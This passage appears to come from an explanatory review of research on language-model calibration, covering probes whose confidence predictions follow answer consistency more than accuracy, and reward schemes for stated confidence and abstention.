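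On science and medicine, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, although the researchers had trained the models only on accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

An example shows what this difference means. Suppose a model answers three questions with four options each.

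| Question | Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Canada | Ottawa 97%, three others 1% each | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney 97%, Canberra and two others 1% each | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Capital of Kazakhstan | 25% for each of four cities | 0.25 | 0 |

If a model's confidence tracks how consistently it gives the same answer, confidence will be low when the model is guessing the capital of Kazakhstan, as it should be. But it will be equally high for Canada and Australia, because the model answers Sydney as consistently as it answers Ottawa, even though Sydney is wrong. Yax and colleagues found many errors like this, in which a model reliably picked a wrong option and the probe predicted that it would be right. In the medical example, the predicted accuracy never fell below the 25% expected from random guessing, although the model's actual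 accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

The models learned to predict some of these errors, but only on questions close to their training data. The arithmetic test used easy multiplications, and the training set included harder multiplications and easy additions and subtractions. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions again followed consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions tended to match consistency instead of accuracy.

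The order of learning fits this pattern. Predictions began to follow consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they came to follow accuracy only later, and only on the training questions. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to that of an outside observer who, after seeing enough of a model's results, can predict how it will do on familiar topics. A model can learn to doubt its answer about Australia after training marks it wrong, but this doesn't teach it to doubt a wrong answer about chemistry that it gives consistently.

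Consistency transfers better because it can be measured on every question. A false belief and a true one can look the same from inside the model if its training text supported both. Yax and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may not be detectable from the inside, but their experiments don't show this. They trained each model on one set of questions at a time, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that confidence comparisons transferred more reliably after training on several subjects together. They also didn't test large models or whether reasoning might expose some mistakes.

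It's also unclear whether the models predict their consistency from their own internal state or from the type of question, since some types tend to get consistent answers. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of each network, its predictions still followed consistency, so the probe wasn't just using the answer probabilities from the final layer. A stronger test would be to train one model to predict another's consistency and see whether it does as well as the other model does at predicting its own.

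The training is still useful. The correlation of 0.81 with accuracy in medicine is high, because a capable model is usually right when it is consistent. But the remaining errors are the ones the model makes confidently and repeatedly, which are the errors users most need to be warned about.

### Better statements and better actions

Each of these methods trains the model to state its uncertainty, but not to act on it. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, an answer with honestly stated confidence *p* earns *p*² on average, which is above zero unless the answer is certainly wrong. A model that could withhold its answer for a reward of zero would therefore never gain by doing so. Like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, this reward encourages the model to answer everything, although it also trains the model to label its guesses honestly.

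The labels are still well suited to decisions that someone else makes. Suppose a program keeps an answer only if the stated confidence *q* is above a threshold *t*, and scores 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for a withheld one. (This is the earlier scoring rule, with a penalty *L* for mistakes, divided by 1 + *L*.) If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average scores are

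right answer: ∫₀^*q* (1 − *t*) d*t* = *q* − *q*²/2

wrong answer: −∫₀^*q* *t* d*t* = −*q*²/2

Doubling them gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² and −*q*², the rewards that Damani and colleagues used. Their method therefore trains the model to state the confidence that would serve such a program best when nobody knows in advance how bad a mistake will be. They also tried a simpler use of the trained confidence: the model answered each question several times, and a program weighted each answer by its stated confidence. This picked the right answer more often than a plain majority vote.

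Training can instead reward abstaining directly. In another comparison by Damani and colleagues, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. Under this reward, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, but there is no incentive to distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% one. When the researchers made this model answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the model trained to state its confidence. They didn't report how well either model chose when to abstain, so the experiment shows only that training a model to abstain did little to calibrate its stated confidence.

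A model's actions can also improve without any change in the confidence it states. Fine-tuning reduced the regret of small models that could consult an expert, and using probes to force or block tool calls reduced unnecessary calls. Neither method trained the models to express their confidence better.

A researcher could train both skills by stating a threshold in each prompt, varying it from question to question, and scoring answers and abstentions by the rule above. To do well at every threshold, the model would need to estimate how likely it is to be right and act on that estimate. It would probably still answer "Sydney" at a threshold of 90%, unless its training had included questions similar enough to teach it that it gets this kind wrong.
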